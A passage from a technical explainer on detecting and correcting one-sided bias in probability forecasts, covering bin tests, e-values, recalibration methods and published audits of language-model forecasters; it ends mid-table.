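This makes the bands wide. Delong and colleagues simulated 1,000 records of 1,000 amounts, with predictions from 10 to 15, then raised every amount by 0.5 so that the predictions were too low. Their test detected the bias in 291 records. A pooled test would have detected it almost every time, because the shift was more than seven times the standard error of the average. When they grouped observations by the six predicted values, the band detected the bias in 995 records and gave false alarms in only 16 of 1,000 records without a shift. Grouping had no drawback here because all the predictions in a group were identical.

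On the five-bin record, a band built from the five groups would miss the bias, because detecting it requires a gap of about 2.9 standard errors in at least one bin and the largest gap is 1.38 standard errors. Bands are more useful in very large records. For example, Delong and colleagues rejected a model of French motor insurance claims using 678,007 policies, which they grouped into 5,000 bins to save computing time.

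### Trying several bin widths

*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tests calibration with several numbers of bins instead of choosing one. For each number, it estimates the average squared calibration error and subtracts the amount that chance alone is expected to add. It rejects calibration if any result exceeds a threshold based on what a perfectly calibrated model would produce, adjusted for running several tests.

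T-Cal squares the errors, which removes their sign. Trying several bin widths also means a bias must be somewhat larger to be detectable, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can reliably detect every continuous pattern of miscalibration, however jagged, so T-Cal assumes the pattern is fairly smooth. T-Cal is meant for models that can give any probability, and they recommend classical tests for forecasters who use a limited set of values. Wide bins are enough to detect a one-sided bias, so an auditor looking for one gains little from finer bins.

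*V-ECE* estimates the size of the calibration error without bins. It divides the record into five parts and, for each part, learns a correction from the other four. If the correction indicates that a held-out forecast is too high, the method takes forecast minus outcome, and if too low, outcome minus forecast. The average of these differences is the estimated error. Misjudging the direction can only lower the expected estimate, so on average the estimate never exceeds the true error.

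V-ECE was tested on predictions from 176 real yes-or-no classifiers, with simulated outcomes so that the true errors were known. The typical estimate was 84% of the true absolute error. Versions of V-ECE with different corrections overestimated the error in 13 to 34% of trials, while most methods that used the same data to fit and evaluate the correction overestimated it in 69 to 98%. V-ECE gives an estimate but no p-value.

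V-ECE can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which differ from overprediction and underprediction because they depend on which side of 50% the forecast lies. The five-bin forecaster's probabilities are too high everywhere, so the 10% and 30% forecasts are underconfident and the 70% and 90% forecasts are overconfident. Without the 50% forecasts, which belong to neither side, the observed gaps amount to 3.1 points of underconfidence and 3.8 points of overconfidence. An auditor who read only these two figures would mistake a single upward bias for two separate faults of similar size.

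The method's mathematics doesn't require a split at 50%. Its main theorem also covers one measure that counts only forecasts above the true probability and another that counts only those below it. An auditor could use these two measures to separate overprediction from underprediction.

### Why repeated checking raises false alarms

An ordinary p-value is calculated as if the auditor had decided in advance when to run the test. If the auditor instead runs the pooled test at the 0.05 level after every new outcome and stops as soon as it is significant, each check is another chance for a false alarm, as with testing many bins. A calibrated forecaster fails at least one of five evenly spaced checks about 14% of the time, and at least one of ten about 19%. With a check after each of 200 outcomes, the figure is roughly 40%, and it keeps growing as long as the checks continue.

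If the auditor plans only a few checks, such as one each quarter, a Bonferroni correction is enough. For continuous monitoring, e-values work better.

### Betting against the forecasts

An e-value measures the evidence against calibration and, under the right conditions, remains valid however often the auditor looks. One way to calculate it is to choose a shift before seeing any outcomes, such as lowering every forecast's log-odds by 0.4. The shift turns each forecast p into an alternative probability q. The e-value starts at 1, and after each outcome the auditor multiplies it by

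q/p if the event happened, or (1−q)/(1−p) if it did not

The product is a running likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcomes so far under the shifted forecasts divided by their probability under the original ones. For example, the shift changes a forecast of 50% to 40.1%. The e-value is then multiplied by 0.80 if the event happens and by 1.20 if it doesn't. When 50% is the correct probability, the two factors average exactly 1.

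This is like betting against the forecaster at fair odds. *Bet on Features* (2026), which audits forecasts of quantities, calls the running product a skeptic's wealth. The skeptic starts with $1 and can adjust each bet based on earlier outcomes, but must place it before seeing the next one. If the forecasts are calibrated, no such strategy makes money on average. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) sets the threshold using Ville's inequality, which says that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. The threshold is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 for a rate of 1%.

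The result depends on how well the auditor chose the shift. These are the e-values after all 200 five-bin forecasts:

| Shift in log-odds, fixed in advance | E-value |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.8 |
| −0.2 | 10 |
| −0.4 | 27 |
| −0.8 | 3.4 |
| −1.0 | 0.17 |
| +0.4 | 0.0002 |

A shift of −0.4 gives about 27, above the threshold of 20, so the auditor can report overprediction. That shift happens to be close to −0.44, the shift that fits the record best. With smaller shifts the skeptic bets too cautiously, and with a shift of −1 the skeptic bets so heavily that they lose money even though the direction is right.

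The e-value keeps the sign of the error because the auditor chooses the direction of the shift. The auditor can check for both overprediction and underprediction by averaging the e-values for shifts of −0.4 and +0.4. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) notes that an average of e-values is itself an e-value. For this record the average is about 13, which is below 20.

Allowing checks at any time reduces power. Suppose the true log-odds are 0.4 below every forecast. A one-sided pooled test, run once after 200 forecasts, detects the bias about 75% of the time. The e-value reaches 20 at some point during those 200 forecasts a little under 60% of the time. If it does, the auditor can stop immediately, and if not, the auditor can keep collecting forecasts without invalidating the test. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*,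 apply the same idea to comparing two forecasters. In their rainfall example, the e-values led to the same conclusions as standard tests.

The path of the e-value can also show when a problem began. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) interprets a rising e-value as a period of miscalibration. A falling one suggests either that the forecasts are calibrated or that the type of error has changed. The e-values in that paper don't identify the type of error, but an e-value based on a fixed downward shift responds mainly to overprediction.

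Multiplying the results requires each forecast to be correct given the earlier outcomes in the product. Forecasts with overlapping periods can violate this requirement. Suppose a forecaster gives twenty companies a 10% chance of failing this year, and a recession makes the first five fail. The right probability for the rest is then no longer 10%, but multiplying the results would still count each failure as new evidence.

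When forecasts are issued regularly for several periods ahead, the auditor can divide the record into series that don't overlap, multiply within each series and average the results. But *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* shows that this average does not generally remain valid when checked at arbitrary times, and warns that restoring this validity can severely reduce power. Bröcker suggests a similar division for the maximum deviation, with a Bonferroni correction across the series.

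### The safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, use the data to choose the bet. Their practical version works as follows:

1. Divide the record at random into two parts.
2. Fit an isotonic regression to the first part, which gives an alternative probability q for each forecast.
3. Calculate the likelihood ratio on the second part.
4. Repeat with new random divisions, average the results and reject calibration if the average exceeds 20.

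The auditor doesn't have to choose bins or guess the direction of the bias. The test bets on overprediction where the fitted curve lies below the forecast and on underprediction where it lies above. The final number combines both kinds of bet, so the auditor has to look at the curve to see the direction of the bias.

Henzi and colleagues compared the safe test with the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test in simulations with 1,024 to 8,192 forecasts. At a nominal level of 5%, the safe test rejected calibrated forecasts 0 to 1% of the time, and the ordinary test rejected them 4.5 to 6.2% of the time. The safe test also had less power to detect real errors. Henzi and colleagues attribute the lower power to dividing the data and to errors in estimating q, because a version given the true probabilities had power comparable to the ordinary test. They consider the lower power acceptable because analysts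 often run the ordinary test on very large datasets.

In their example of credit card defaults in Taiwan, the ordinary test's p-values for one set of predictions ranged from 0 to 0.91 across 80 reasonable ways of drawing the bins. The safe test avoids this dependence on the choice of bins, and it gave clear evidence against the original model.

The random divisions require a complete batch of outcomes, so this version isn't designed for checking after every outcome. An auditor can run it on successive batches and multiply the e-values, as long as each batch meets the same condition about earlier outcomes.

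### When plain bins are enough

Plain bins are enough for most audits of one-sided bias if the auditor fixes the edges in advance, uses the pooled gap as the main test and runs it once. Bins can work as well as newer methods even when forecasts can take any value. In the V-ECE benchmark, 15 equal-count bins estimated the absolute error of yes-or-no classifiers about as accurately as the default version of V-ECE.

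A cumulative difference plot is useful when nearly every forecast is different or when moving a bin edge changes the test's result. The auditor can show it beside the binned results without running another test. Isotonic regression is a good choice for the reliability diagram if it's reasonable to assume that events with higher forecasts are more likely.

E-values are worth the loss of power if someone would act on an early warning, for example by withdrawing a forecasting model that understates the risk of accidents. In that case, the auditor should write the shift, its direction and the threshold into the protocol before seeing any outcomes. If nobody would act before the end of the year, it's better to wait and run the pooled test once.

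## Why symmetric corrections leave one-sided bias in place

After an audit finds a bias, the next step is to correct the forecasts. Most corrections work on the log-odds scale and have the same form:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

A slope a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a slope between 0 and 1 moves them towards it. The intercept b moves every forecast in the same direction, up if b is positive and down if it is negative. The Cox test estimates both numbers, so an auditor who has run it already has a candidate correction.

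If b is zero, the correction is symmetric. A forecast of 50% doesn't move, because its log-odds are zero. Forecasts of 30% and 70% have log-odds of the same size with opposite signs, so they move by equal amounts in opposite directions. With a slope of 2, for example, they become 16% and 84%. No slope can move both forecasts in the same direction, which is what correcting a one-sided bias requires.

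Two popular corrections, temperature scaling and extremizing, are symmetric when applied to yes-or-no forecasts. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T, so the slope a is 1/T. Extremizing multiplies them by a constant above 1. Platt scaling normally uses logistic regression to fit both the slope a and the intercept b to past outcomes, but some papers use the name for a slope alone.

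### Correcting the five-bin record

The table shows the effect of three corrections on the record of 200 forecasts in which 100 events were expected and 85 happened. A lower Brier score is better.

| Original forecast | Best slope (a = 0.98) | Extremized (a = √3) | Best shift (b = −0.44) | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 30% | 30.3% | 18.7% | 21.6% | 22.5% |
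| 50% | 50% | 50% | 39.1% | 40% |
| 70% | 69.7% | 81.3% | 60.0% | 60% |
| 90% | 89.6% | 97.8% | 85.2% | 85% |
| **Expected events** | 100 | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| **Brier score** | 0.172 | 0.181 | 0.166 | |

The uncorrected forecasts also score 0.172. The best slope is so close to 1 that an auditor who fitted only a slope would conclude the forecasts needed no correction. Extremizing by √3, or about 1.73, makes the score worse. It lowers the 10% and 30% forecasts, which were too high, but raises the 70% and 90% forecasts, which were also too high. The forecast total stays 15 events above the number that occurred. The shift removes this excess and brings every bin within two percentage points of its observed frequency.

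The total stays the same under a symmetric correction only because this record has as many forecasts at 10% as at 90%, and as many at 30% as at 70%. If nearly all the forecasts are below 50%, extremizing lowers nearly all of them and can appear to remove overprediction. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to events that happen 10% of the time. A slope of 1.58 and a shift of −0.81 both turn 20% into 10%, so they fit the record equally well. But the slope would raise a later forecast of 80% to 90%, while the shift would lower it to 64%. An auditor who has seen only low forecasts should therefore not apply the correction to high ones.

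### Slope-only corrections on real data

Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning*, trained several models on records of German organ donors to predict whether both of a donor's kidneys would go unused. The calibration intercept was 0.49 for a gradient boosting model and 0.22 for a neural network, which suggests their predicted risks were too low. Temperature scaling, which has no intercept, left both figures almost unchanged. Platt scaling improved the calibration of both kinds of model.

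Researchers sometimes leave out the intercept on purpose. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with a neural network that was right about 94% of the time but whose probabilities were too close to 50%. One group saw the original probabilities, another saw corrected ones, and a third saw only the network's yes-or-no answers.

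The researchers corrected the network with a slope alone so that no image would cross the 50% line and accuracy would stay the same. The correction cut the network's calibration error, measured as a mean squared gap, from 0.036 to 0.005. But because no image crossed the line, the corrected network still classified 53.7% of the images as blasts, when only half of them were.

The study also measured the novices' slopes and intercepts separately, before they saw the network's output and again after they lost access to it. At first, their forecasts were far too extreme. The group that later saw the original probabilities had an average slope of 0.29, at which a stated 90% corresponds to a true frequency of about 65%. Practice with the cautious network raised the slope to 0.55, while the slopes in the other two groups barely changed. The intercepts started between 0.07 and 0.13, which means the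 novices slightly underpredicted blasts, and shrank to around zero in all three groups. The novices knew that half the cells would be blasts, which probably helped keep their one-sided bias small. A slope is the right correction for people like these, but it's worth measuring both the slope and the intercept before choosing a correction.

### Why the AIA Forecaster extremizes

The AIA Forecaster, built by a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs a language model ten times on each question. A supervising model resolves disagreements between the runs, and the system then extremizes the result by multiplying its log-odds by √3. Alur and colleagues added this last step because they found that language models hedge towards 50%. In one of their examples, a model forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It calculated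 that the record had a more than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Extremizing turns 97% into 99.8%.

They compared several corrections on questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. These are the Brier scores, compared with 0.1140 for the uncorrected average of ten runs:

| Correction | Set in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
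|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremized average of log-odds | 0.1085 | | |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The first column uses Platt scaling with a slope of √3 and no intercept. In the middle column, each forecast was corrected using a fit to all the others. In the last column, the fits came from the questions that Halawi and colleagues published.

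Alur and colleagues fixed the slope at √3 to avoid overfitting to their benchmarks. In hindsight, the best slope for their system was 2.27. The table supports their caution, since a slope fitted on the same benchmark did barely better than √3, and one fitted on other questions did worse than √3 but better than no correction.

Some of the improvement may not come from the slope. The score of 0.1076 is also the one reported for the complete system, which includes the supervising model and scored 0.1125 before any scaling. Measured from 0.1125, the improvement is about 4% instead of 6%. Either way, the Brier scores suggest that the forecasts were too close to 50% on these questions. They don't show whether the forecasts were also too high or too low overall, because a slope can improve the score while leaving such a bias in place.

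The largest improvements came from forecasts between 60 and 80%, followed by those between 20 and 40%. Alur and colleagues warn that extremizing helps only when the forecast is already on the right side of 50%. A one-sided bias puts some forecasts on the wrong side. In the five-bin record, events forecast at 50% happened 40% of the time. If the same shift applies at 55%, the true frequency there is about 44%, but extremizing would raise the forecast to 59%.

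### The same slope on a newer forecaster

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tried the same slope on forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with access to web search. The Brier score worsened by 1.68%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, but the paper didn't report a test of whether this increase could be due to chance. It included the slope only as a comparison for its main method, which reconciles forecasts on related questions.

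One-sided bias could cause the worse score, as it does in the five-bin record, where extremizing raises the score by 5%. But extremizing by √3 would also worsen a perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected score, from 0.170 to about 0.178 if the forecasts were spread like those in the five-bin design. It can even worsen the score of a forecaster who hedges slightly, because √3 overcorrects. The worse score therefore shows only that the slope was too large for these forecasts.

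Random variation between runs is a strong candidate explanation. The AIA Forecaster extremizes a forecast that combines ten runs. Yuan and colleagues describe their input as an ensemble mean, but the uncorrected score of 0.1517 is from a single run, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1417. Noise spreads forecasts out without adding information, so the most extreme ones tend to be too extreme already, and extremizing amplifies the noise.

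Other differences could matter too. The AIA Forecaster mostly used an older model, OpenAI's o3. The instructions to GPT-5.1 described it as a well-calibrated forecaster and stated that its score would penalize overconfidence. The questions were from May to July 2026, two years later than those in the AIA comparison. Yuan and colleagues also gave their 243 prediction-market questions the same total weight as their 1,344 dataset questions, so a few market questions could move the result.

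Some of their other results are compatible with a one-sided bias. They also asked the model about the opposite of each event, and its Brier score on these questions was 0.176. A forecaster whose two probabilities always summed to 100% would have scored the same on both versions. Extremizing increased the squared error in these sums by 61%. For example, if a model gives 60% both to an event and to its opposite, the sum is 120%. Extremizing by √3 raises it to 134%, whereas a downward shift would reduce it. But averaging ten runs cut the same squared error by 76%, so much of the inconsistency was noise.

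Yuan and colleagues also tried multiplying every probability by the same constant, slightly below 1, which improved the Brier score by 1.2%. This lowers every forecast, so it would help a forecaster who overpredicts. However, it lowers a 90% forecast by nine times as many points as a 10% forecast, so it would also help one who is overconfident only at high probabilities. The signed gaps in each bin would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper reports only scores and inconsistencies.

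Whether language models hedge depends on how the probability is obtained. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses the chance that the model writes "Yes" rather than "No" after reasoning about the question. The reasoning often strengthens the model's preference for one answer, which pushes the probability close to 0 or 100%. Extremizing would make such forecasts worse.

### Extremizing from a shared prior

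The value √3 comes from a different problem, in which each expert knows part of the relevant information. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that averaging these experts' forecasts gives a result too close to the prior, the estimate everyone would make without private information, because each forecast is pulled towards it. If the prior is known, multiplying the average's distance from it by a fixed factor gives a better worst-case guarantee. The best factor for the paper's guarantee approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. For example, if the prior for economic growth is 3% and many experts' forecasts average 2%, the adjusted forecast is about 1.3%.

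The theorem therefore concerns distance from a known prior in the forecast's units, not distance from 50% in log-odds. It also requires that each additional expert's information be worth less than the last, in a precise sense. No single factor suits every group. The average needs no adjustment if all the experts have the same information, but it needs a large one if their information is independent. Ten runs of one language model share most of their information, so the theorem gives little support for using √3 on them, and the evidence for that value has to come from the outcomes.

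Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, show how starting from 50% can push a forecast the wrong way. Suppose everyone begins with a prior of 70%, and private information lowers the average forecast to 60%. The information points down, but ordinary extremizing by √3 raises the forecast to 67%. Extremizing from the prior lowers it to 52%. On the log-odds scale, the formula is

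new log-odds = prior log-odds + a × (old log-odds − prior log-odds)

This is the general correction with an intercept of (1 − a) × prior log-odds, where a is the slope. For a prior of 70% and a slope of √3, the intercept is −0.62.

Peker and Wilkening estimate the prior without past outcomes by asking each forecaster for a probability and for a guess at the average of everyone else's. They fit a line that predicts the guess from the forecaster's own probability. Under their assumptions, the guess equals the forecaster's own probability only when that probability is the prior. For example, if the line is guess = 28% + 0.6 × own probability, the prior is 70%. In the 2022 draft of their paper, they tested the method on 910 tasks, including judging whether a state's largest city is its capital and whether an artwork is worth more than $10,000. The method improved calibration compared with several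 other ways of combining forecasts.

This intercept corrects for caution around a prior other than 50%, but it doesn't correct overprediction everywhere. A forecast equal to the prior still stays fixed, and forecasts on either side of it move in opposite directions. With a prior of 70%, the five-bin forecaster's 90% forecasts would rise even though they were already too high. A one-sided bias like this needs a pure shift, which moves every forecast between 0 and 100%.

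*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also explains extremizing as a way to remove repeated copies of the prior from an average of forecasts. Its methods include the prior, such as the event's frequency in past data, in the combined forecast through an intercept. When past outcomes are available, this intercept doesn't have to depend on the slope.

### Fitting an intercept for each source

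*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted a slope and an intercept to each model's probabilities, separately for each domain, and tested this correction on forecasts left out of the fit. Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models without training for the task, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for three trained models. The paper treats these figures as a limit on what such a correction can achieve, because the correction needs known outcomes from the same domain. The figures combine the effects of slope and intercept, so they don't show how much of the error was one-sided.

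A single intercept can miss biases that differ between sources of questions. If forecasts are 10 points too high on questions from one source and 10 points too low on an equal number from another, the overall gap is zero and the best shift is close to zero. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, adds a separate offset for each of the nine sources in ForecastBench:

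new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b + offset for the source

The fit penalizes the square of each offset, which keeps the offset for a source with few questions close to zero unless the evidence is strong. Offsets are plausible here because event rates differ greatly between sources. Events happened in about 58% of the stock-price questions, 99% of those on swimming world records and almost none of those asking whether armed conflict would increase tenfold.

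Murphy justifies the offsets by noting that the model tends to be overconfident on questions from one prediction market and underconfident on those from an economic database. But an offset moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, so it can't correct overconfidence or underconfidence when the forecasts lie on both sides of 50%. Correcting these would require a separate slope for each source. Offsets are appropriate if the model overpredicts on one source and underpredicts on another.

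The measured benefit was small. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, offsets raised the score by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale when the model couldn't see market prices, compared with 1.5 points for ordinary Platt scaling. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall gain from calibration. Even these results may be optimistic, because each forecast was excluded from the data used to fit its correction, but forecasts on the same question for other dates could remain.

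*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) keeps small groups from getting extreme corrections in another way. It fits one slope and intercept to all earlier outcomes and another pair to each group, then takes a weighted average of the two pairs. A group with n outcomes gets a weight of n/(n + 50) for its own fit. Suppose the overall shift is −0.1 and the fit to a group with 10 outcomes gives −1.3. The group's weight is one sixth, so its shift becomes −0.3. With 200 outcomes, the weight would be four fifths and the shift about −1.1.

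### When an intercept does harm

With a small record, an intercept can easily fit noise. If a calibrated forecaster makes 40 forecasts spread like those in the five-bin design, the standard error of the fitted shift is 0.38. About a third of the time, the shift will move a 50% forecast by nine points or more by chance alone. As a rough rule, fitting a shift improves the expected Brier score only if the real gap is larger than its standard error. That standard error is 6.5 points with 40 forecasts and 2.9 with 200.

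Rare events make this worse. If none of 40 events forecast at 1% happened, the best-fitting shift is minus infinity, which turns every forecast into 0%. A penalty on large shifts prevents this. More flexible corrections need even more data. Schliephacke and colleagues fitted their corrections on 490 donors, and isotonic regression overfitted. But on nearly 5,000 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, isotonic regression and Platt scaling had almost identical Brier scores, both about 0.076.

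An intercept can also become outdated. Suppose events with a 20% forecast happened 10% of the time during the audit, so the auditor shifts the log-odds by −0.81 to turn 20% into 10%. The next year the events become twice as common, but the forecaster doesn't notice and still says 20%. The original forecasts are now right, and the corrected ones are 10 points too low. If the forecaster had noticed the change and raised the forecasts, the old shift might still work. The correction depends on the relationship between forecasts and outcomes staying the same, even if the base rate changes.

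A change in the mix of questions can cause the same problem, because each source may need a different shift. If the auditor included questions that could so far have resolved only as "yes", the fitted intercept will also be too high, and the correction will shift every future forecast too far toward "yes". A symmetric correction with a fixed slope can't correct a one-sided bias, but it avoids these risks, which is an advantage when the record is small and the main fault is underconfidence.

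### Fitting the correction and checking it again

An auditor can limit these risks by working in this order:

1. Calculate the signed gaps and run the Cox test. If the slope is close to 1 and the gaps share a sign, fit only a shift. If the forecasts are too extreme or too timid but have no overall bias, fit only a slope. Fit both if there is good evidence of both faults.
2. Fit the correction on the earlier part of the record, using only outcomes that were known before the later forecasts. Keep all forecasts on the same question in the same part.
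3. Apply the correction, unchanged, to the later part. Compare the signed gaps and the Brier score with those of the uncorrected forecasts.
4. Write down the slope, the intercept, the questions they apply to and a date for the next audit.

Checking a fitted shift on the data used to fit it is useless, because the fit makes the expected and actual totals equal. Cross-validation, which divides the record into parts and corrects each using a fit to the others, has a less obvious version of this problem. Parts with a higher gap than the rest are corrected too little, and parts with a lower gap are corrected too much. If the parts are equal in size, these errors nearly cancel in the total, so the pooled gap will be close to zero even if the correction would fail on new questions. The cross-validated Brier score is still informative, but testing the pooled gap requires a part of the record that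 was not used in any of the fits.

The new check also needs enough data. If the auditor splits the five-bin record in half, the 95% interval for the gap in the later half extends about 8 points either way, so a correction that left the original 7.5-point bias untouched could still pass. A record that small may be enough to detect a bias and suggest a correction, but the auditor needs new forecasts to test whether the correction worked.

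The check must include the Brier score because a correction can improve calibration by making the forecasts useless. With a slope near zero and a suitable intercept, every forecast becomes roughly the base rate. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that Platt scaling and a related method often cut calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03 but left the Brier scores high. A correction that removes the signed gap but worsens the Brier score on new forecasts has probably thrown away information from the original forecasts.

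## Auditing language models that forecast events

The direction of a language model's forecast errors determines whether its forecasts need a shift. Several older models overestimated the probability of events on questions from forecasting platforms. Newer models err in different directions, and a single model can overestimate probabilities on one kind of question and underestimate them on another.

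### Older models overpredicted

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They usually asked each model each question three times within two days of the question opening, so the answers could not have been in the training data. The 1,007 forecasts averaged 57.35%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened, a signed gap of +12 points. The researchers compared this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks them.

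This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because there were only 31 outcomes. If the average forecast on each question was near 57%, about 18 events should have happened. The pooled gap test then gives a z-score of about 1.4 and a p-value of about 0.17. The models' forecasts clearly tended to be above 50%, but calibrated forecasts could have produced a gap this large by chance.

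*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used a much larger set, 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Three models received each question's title and background and replied with a single number, without searching for news.

| Model | Brier score | Signed gap (points) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | +11.8 | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | +7.1 | 7.9 |
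| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | +14.0 | 14.9 |

If the questions were independent, these gaps are between four and eight times their standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The last two columns also suggest that the bias was one-sided. ECE equals the size of the pooled gap only if all the bins err in the same direction. Here the two figures are nearly equal, which leaves little room for errors in the other direction. (GPT-4o's ECE is slightly below its gap, which should be impossible if each bin uses its mean forecast. The calculation may have used the midpoints of the bins instead.)

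Agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it seems. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so they mostly went wrong on the same questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome.

The models made their forecasts in 2025, so they may have had access to some of the answers. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. He argues that leaks make the measured bias too small, but they can exaggerate it if the models mostly recall events that happened. Dropping the flagged questions doesn't solve this, because the filter also removes easy questions that the models forecast correctly without a leak and keeps the ones they got wrong.

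On the same questions, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, and its calibration curve stayed close to the diagonal. The crowd could follow the news while a question was open, so this comparison doesn't isolate the models' judgement.

### Hedging can look like a lean towards yes

The AIA Forecaster extremizes its forecasts because its developers found that language models hedge towards 50%. Hedging and a lean towards "yes" need different corrections, but both can produce a positive pooled gap when most questions resolve "no".

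Binary questions on forecasting platforms usually resolve "no". Metaculus reported that 80% did so in its bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, and 67% in its spring 2026 tournament, which is close to the roughly 70% on its main site. A bot that forecast a 27% chance of "yes" on every question would have overpredicted by 7 percentage points in the first tournament and underpredicted by 6 in the second.

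The table shows two hypothetical forecasters who start from calibrated probabilities. One hedges by moving each forecast 30% of the way to 50%, and the other leans towards "yes" by moving each forecast 10% of the way to 100%.

| Questions that resolve "yes" | Signed gap, hedging (points) | Signed gap, leaning towards "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Metaculus, second quarter of 2025) | +9.0 | +8.0 |
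| 33% (Metaculus, spring 2026) | +5.1 | +6.7 |
| 50% | 0 | +5.0 |
| 80% | −9.0 | +2.0 |

In both tournaments, an auditor could hardly distinguish the two forecasters by their pooled gaps. An auditor who compared the seasons might also conclude that the hedging forecaster had nearly halved its bias, even though only the questions had changed.

Forecasts above 50% distinguish hedging from an upward lean. For an event with a true chance of 80%, the hedging forecaster gives 71%, which is too low, and the leaning one gives 82%, which is too high. Spiro's results fit a lean better than hedging, because events that the models forecast at about 50% happened less than half the time, and hedging doesn't change a 50% forecast. In the silicon crowd study, 45% of the events happened, so hedging could have raised a calibrated average from 45% towards 50%, but not to 57%.

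The published tournament scores compare bots with each other and with professional forecasters, so they don't show the direction of the errors. In spring 2026 the best bots, as a team, scored close to the professionals, but a bot can match a professional's score and still be biased. Developers may also have already corrected for a one-sided bias. For example, Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which often means "no".

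One developer in the 2025 tournament tried a cruder remedy. Their bot had done badly when it predicted "yes", which they attributed to a "positive bias", so they stopped submitting binary forecasts above 50%. They later thought this had been a mistake, because other bots answered those questions correctly. Withholding these forecasts also prevents an auditor from distinguishing hedging from one-sided bias, which requires forecasts on both sides of 50%.

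### Asking about success and failure separately

Another way to separate hedging from a lean is to ask about an event and its opposite. The hedging forecaster above would give 71% and 29%, which add up to 100%, while the leaning one would give 82% and 28%, which add up to 110%.

Cho and Koshiyama's OptimismBench uses such inverted pairs, asking for the chances of success and failure in scenarios such as a student taking an exam. Its score, called Skew, keeps the sign of the inconsistency:

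Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

with both probabilities in percent. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes. Even so, Skew fixes the average error across the two wordings, because exactly one of the two events must happen. Suppose a model gives 60% to success and 55% to failure, for a Skew of +15.

| Scenarios that succeed | Gap on success questions (points) | Gap on failure questions (points) | Average gap (points) |
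|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +20 | −5 | +7.5 |
| 60% | 0 | +15 | +7.5 |
| 75% | −15 | +30 | +7.5 |

The average gap is always half the Skew, but without outcomes nobody can tell how the error divides between success and failure. A positive Skew is therefore evidence of a lean towards whichever event the question names, not of optimism, which is the word Cho and Koshiyama use. A consistent optimist who gives 80% to success and 20% to failure when only half the scenarios succeed would score zero. The paper's startup example (70% for success, 15% for failure) would score −15 and count as pessimistic.

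The 14 models the paper counts as optimistic had Skews from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), although the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. Averaged over both wordings, the models' probabilities therefore ranged from about 4 points too low to about 8 points too high.

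Cho and Koshiyama also compared the average answer to each wording with 50%. GPT-5.4-mini's answers averaged about 7 points above 50% when the question asked about success and 6 points above when it asked about failure, which they call joint inflation rather than directional optimism. Claude Sonnet's averaged about 7 points below 50% for success and 1 point below for failure. They conclude that Claude Sonnet underestimates opportunities, but that conclusion requires knowing that half the scenarios should succeed.

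Several checks suggest that the bias comes from the model rather than one particular prompt. When a scenario stated the probability outright, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models repeated it and the bias disappeared. Changing the language of the question had much less effect than changing the model. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism bias lowered its average estimate by 3.6 points but did not reverse the bias.

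To find out where the lean comes from, Cho and Koshiyama compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with chat versions of the same models that had further training to answer users. These are six of their eleven pairs:

| Model | Skew, base version | Skew, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
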